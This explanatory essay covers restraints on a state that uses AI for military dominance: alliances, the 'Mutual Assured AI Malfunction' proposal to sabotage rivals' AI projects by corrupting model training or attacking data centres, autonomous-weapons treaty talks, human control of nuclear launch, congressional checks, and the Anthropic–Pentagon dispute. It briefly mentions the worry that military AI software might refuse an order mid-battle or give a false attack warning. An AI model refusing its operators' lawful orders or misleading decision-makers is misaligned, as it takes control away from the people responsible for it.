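Weaker states can combine against a strong one, but the strong state can often defeat them or buy them off one at a time. European states formed seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815 before they finally beat it. An alliance protects a country only if the other members will fight for it. Iran and Russia signed a partnership treaty in January 2025, but it did not oblige either to defend the other, and Russia did not go to war when the United States attacked Iran.

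Technology can make alliances less useful. Ten countries with outdated air defences are still open to air attack after they sign a treaty with one another. They need a partner that has better weapons and will share them, as the United States has done with Ukraine, but they then depend on that partner.

A country with its own nuclear force can protect itself without relying on allies. France tested its first bomb in 1960, partly because President de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. The French arsenal was far smaller than the Soviet one, but it only had to be able to inflict more damage than conquering France would be worth to the Soviet Union. The protection is weaker if the arsenal is small enough for the leading state to destroy before it can be used, and a country still trying to build a bomb may provoke the attack it fears.

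### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states try to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would start by spying on its rival's AI projects. If a project looked threatening, the government could secretly corrupt the model's training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre.

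They think the threat would be effective because large data centres are hard to protect. No existing defence can reliably stop a hypersonic missile, and putting a data centre deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long. Hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it there.

For the threat to keep the peace, each side must know what the other would treat as a reason to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems acting as inspectors might examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets.

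Researchers at RAND and elsewhere doubt that governments could detect a threatening project in time. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not a better algorithm, and the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. A foreign government would have to steal such data or guess. Acting too early might start a war over a project that would have failed, while waiting too long might mean the rival already had its advantage.

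Sabotage may also delay a leading state only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. An AI developer can keep copies of a model in several places, so destroying one data centre would slow its work but not erase its progress. The saboteur would have to keep attacking, and the victim would learn something from each attack about how to stop the next.

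The most serious objection to MAIM is the risk of escalation. In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, on the territory of a nuclear power, over a project that had not yet hurt anyone. The victim might mistake the loss of its data centres for the start of a larger attack. If leaders fear this enough to hold back from attacking, the threat won't deter anyone. RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette consider preventive war over AI unlikely. If they are right, the threat of bombing would be hard to believe.

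*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that cyberattacks could usually replace bombs. Training runs are unpredictable, so a secret attack could pass for a technical fault and cause less diplomatic trouble. But a developer that thinks it has a software bug will fix it and carry on. An attack can deter future projects only if the victim realizes it was attacked, and then the victim may retaliate.

Even if MAIM worked between the United States and China, it would do little to protect most other countries. Few of them could sabotage an American AI project and survive the response. MAIM is also meant to stop a state from seeking dominance over other great powers, and the United States did not need such dominance to attack Iran.

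### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Countries have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. They still agreed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely.

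Many states supported new rules on autonomous weapons in 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start negotiations when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in November.

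The United States preferred voluntary guidelines, arguing that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September that this position had hardened over six months and that Russia, India and Turkey supported it. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding treaty, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Most of the states in Geneva replied that the existing laws were not written with automated decisions in mind.

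Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority gave way during the last night of the conference. It had begun the week with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text proposed to "negotiate" an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and an hour and a half later both had gone. (Løvold supports a treaty, but other reports describe the same result.)

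The members instead told a group of experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

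Supporters could negotiate a treaty in a forum where no state has a veto, as they did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the leading states could refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. Both treaties still reduced the use of these weapons, partly by making them disreputable, but this influence can fade when countries feel threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

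A treaty on autonomous weapons might also fail to cover the way armed forces use AI now. Maven proposes targets and people approve them, so a ban on weapons that attack without human intervention would not apply to it, and would probably not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. A rule about how long a person must spend checking each target would be more relevant, but armed forces would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors see whether they followed it.

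### Human control of nuclear launch

Some leading states have agreed more readily to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, did not join either statement.

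These declarations are not binding, and outsiders cannot verify them. They may hold anyway, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still give a president a false warning of an attack and leave him a few minutes to respond. Human control also does not stop a leader who wants to use the weapons.

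### Legislatures and voters

The American Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use force without asking it first, and Congress has trouble stopping them afterwards. In 2020 both houses voted to bar President Trump from fighting Iran without their approval. He vetoed the measure, and the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress has more power over money. In 1973 it cut off funds for American bombing in Cambodia, and the bombing ended that August. By then, most of the American deaths in the Vietnam War had already occurred.

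Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. The requirement would have to be worded carefully. A 2014 bill would have required consultation only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve hardly any soldiers and finish in a day. Presidents can also order covert action, and in some circumstances they can delay telling even the intelligence committees about it.

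Voters can punish a government at elections, but elections come at fixed times and voters have many other concerns. Americans voted in November 2026, more than eight months after the attack on Iran, and the war goes on. Voters may also see little reason to oppose a quick victory over a weak country. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so this restraint is weaker there.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

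Companies can refuse to supply a government or set conditions on how it uses their products. Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but they later failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

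Anthropic argued that current AI models are too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own, and that mass surveillance would threaten Americans' rights. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it can do, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A commander also has good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order during a battle.

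In late February 2026 the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that more often goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Military contractors had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. The Pentagon also told them not to do unrelated business with Anthropic, which could have cost the company far more than the contract was worth.

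Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order blocked the wider campaign against the company, including the ban on unrelated business, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

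Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported on 3 September that a senior Pentagon official said the blacklist still stood. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to regard the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk. The ruling supports the limits on military use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was considering a further challenge.

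The dispute suggests that one company can do little to restrain a government that has other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic in February. Project Maven also continued after Google left it. A refusal would matter more if every leading developer insisted on the same conditions, or if the company refusing had a model that nobody else could match.

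Anthropic's conditions were also narrow. They would have allowed officers to use Claude to help choose targets in Iran, as long as a person approved each one. A company that objected to the war itself would have had to refuse the contract.

Some people who share Anthropic's concerns may still not want a company to make these decisions, since nobody elected its managers and another company might set worse conditions. Congress could instead write limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into law. Those limits would apply to every supplier, so a future president could not avoid them just by switching suppliers.
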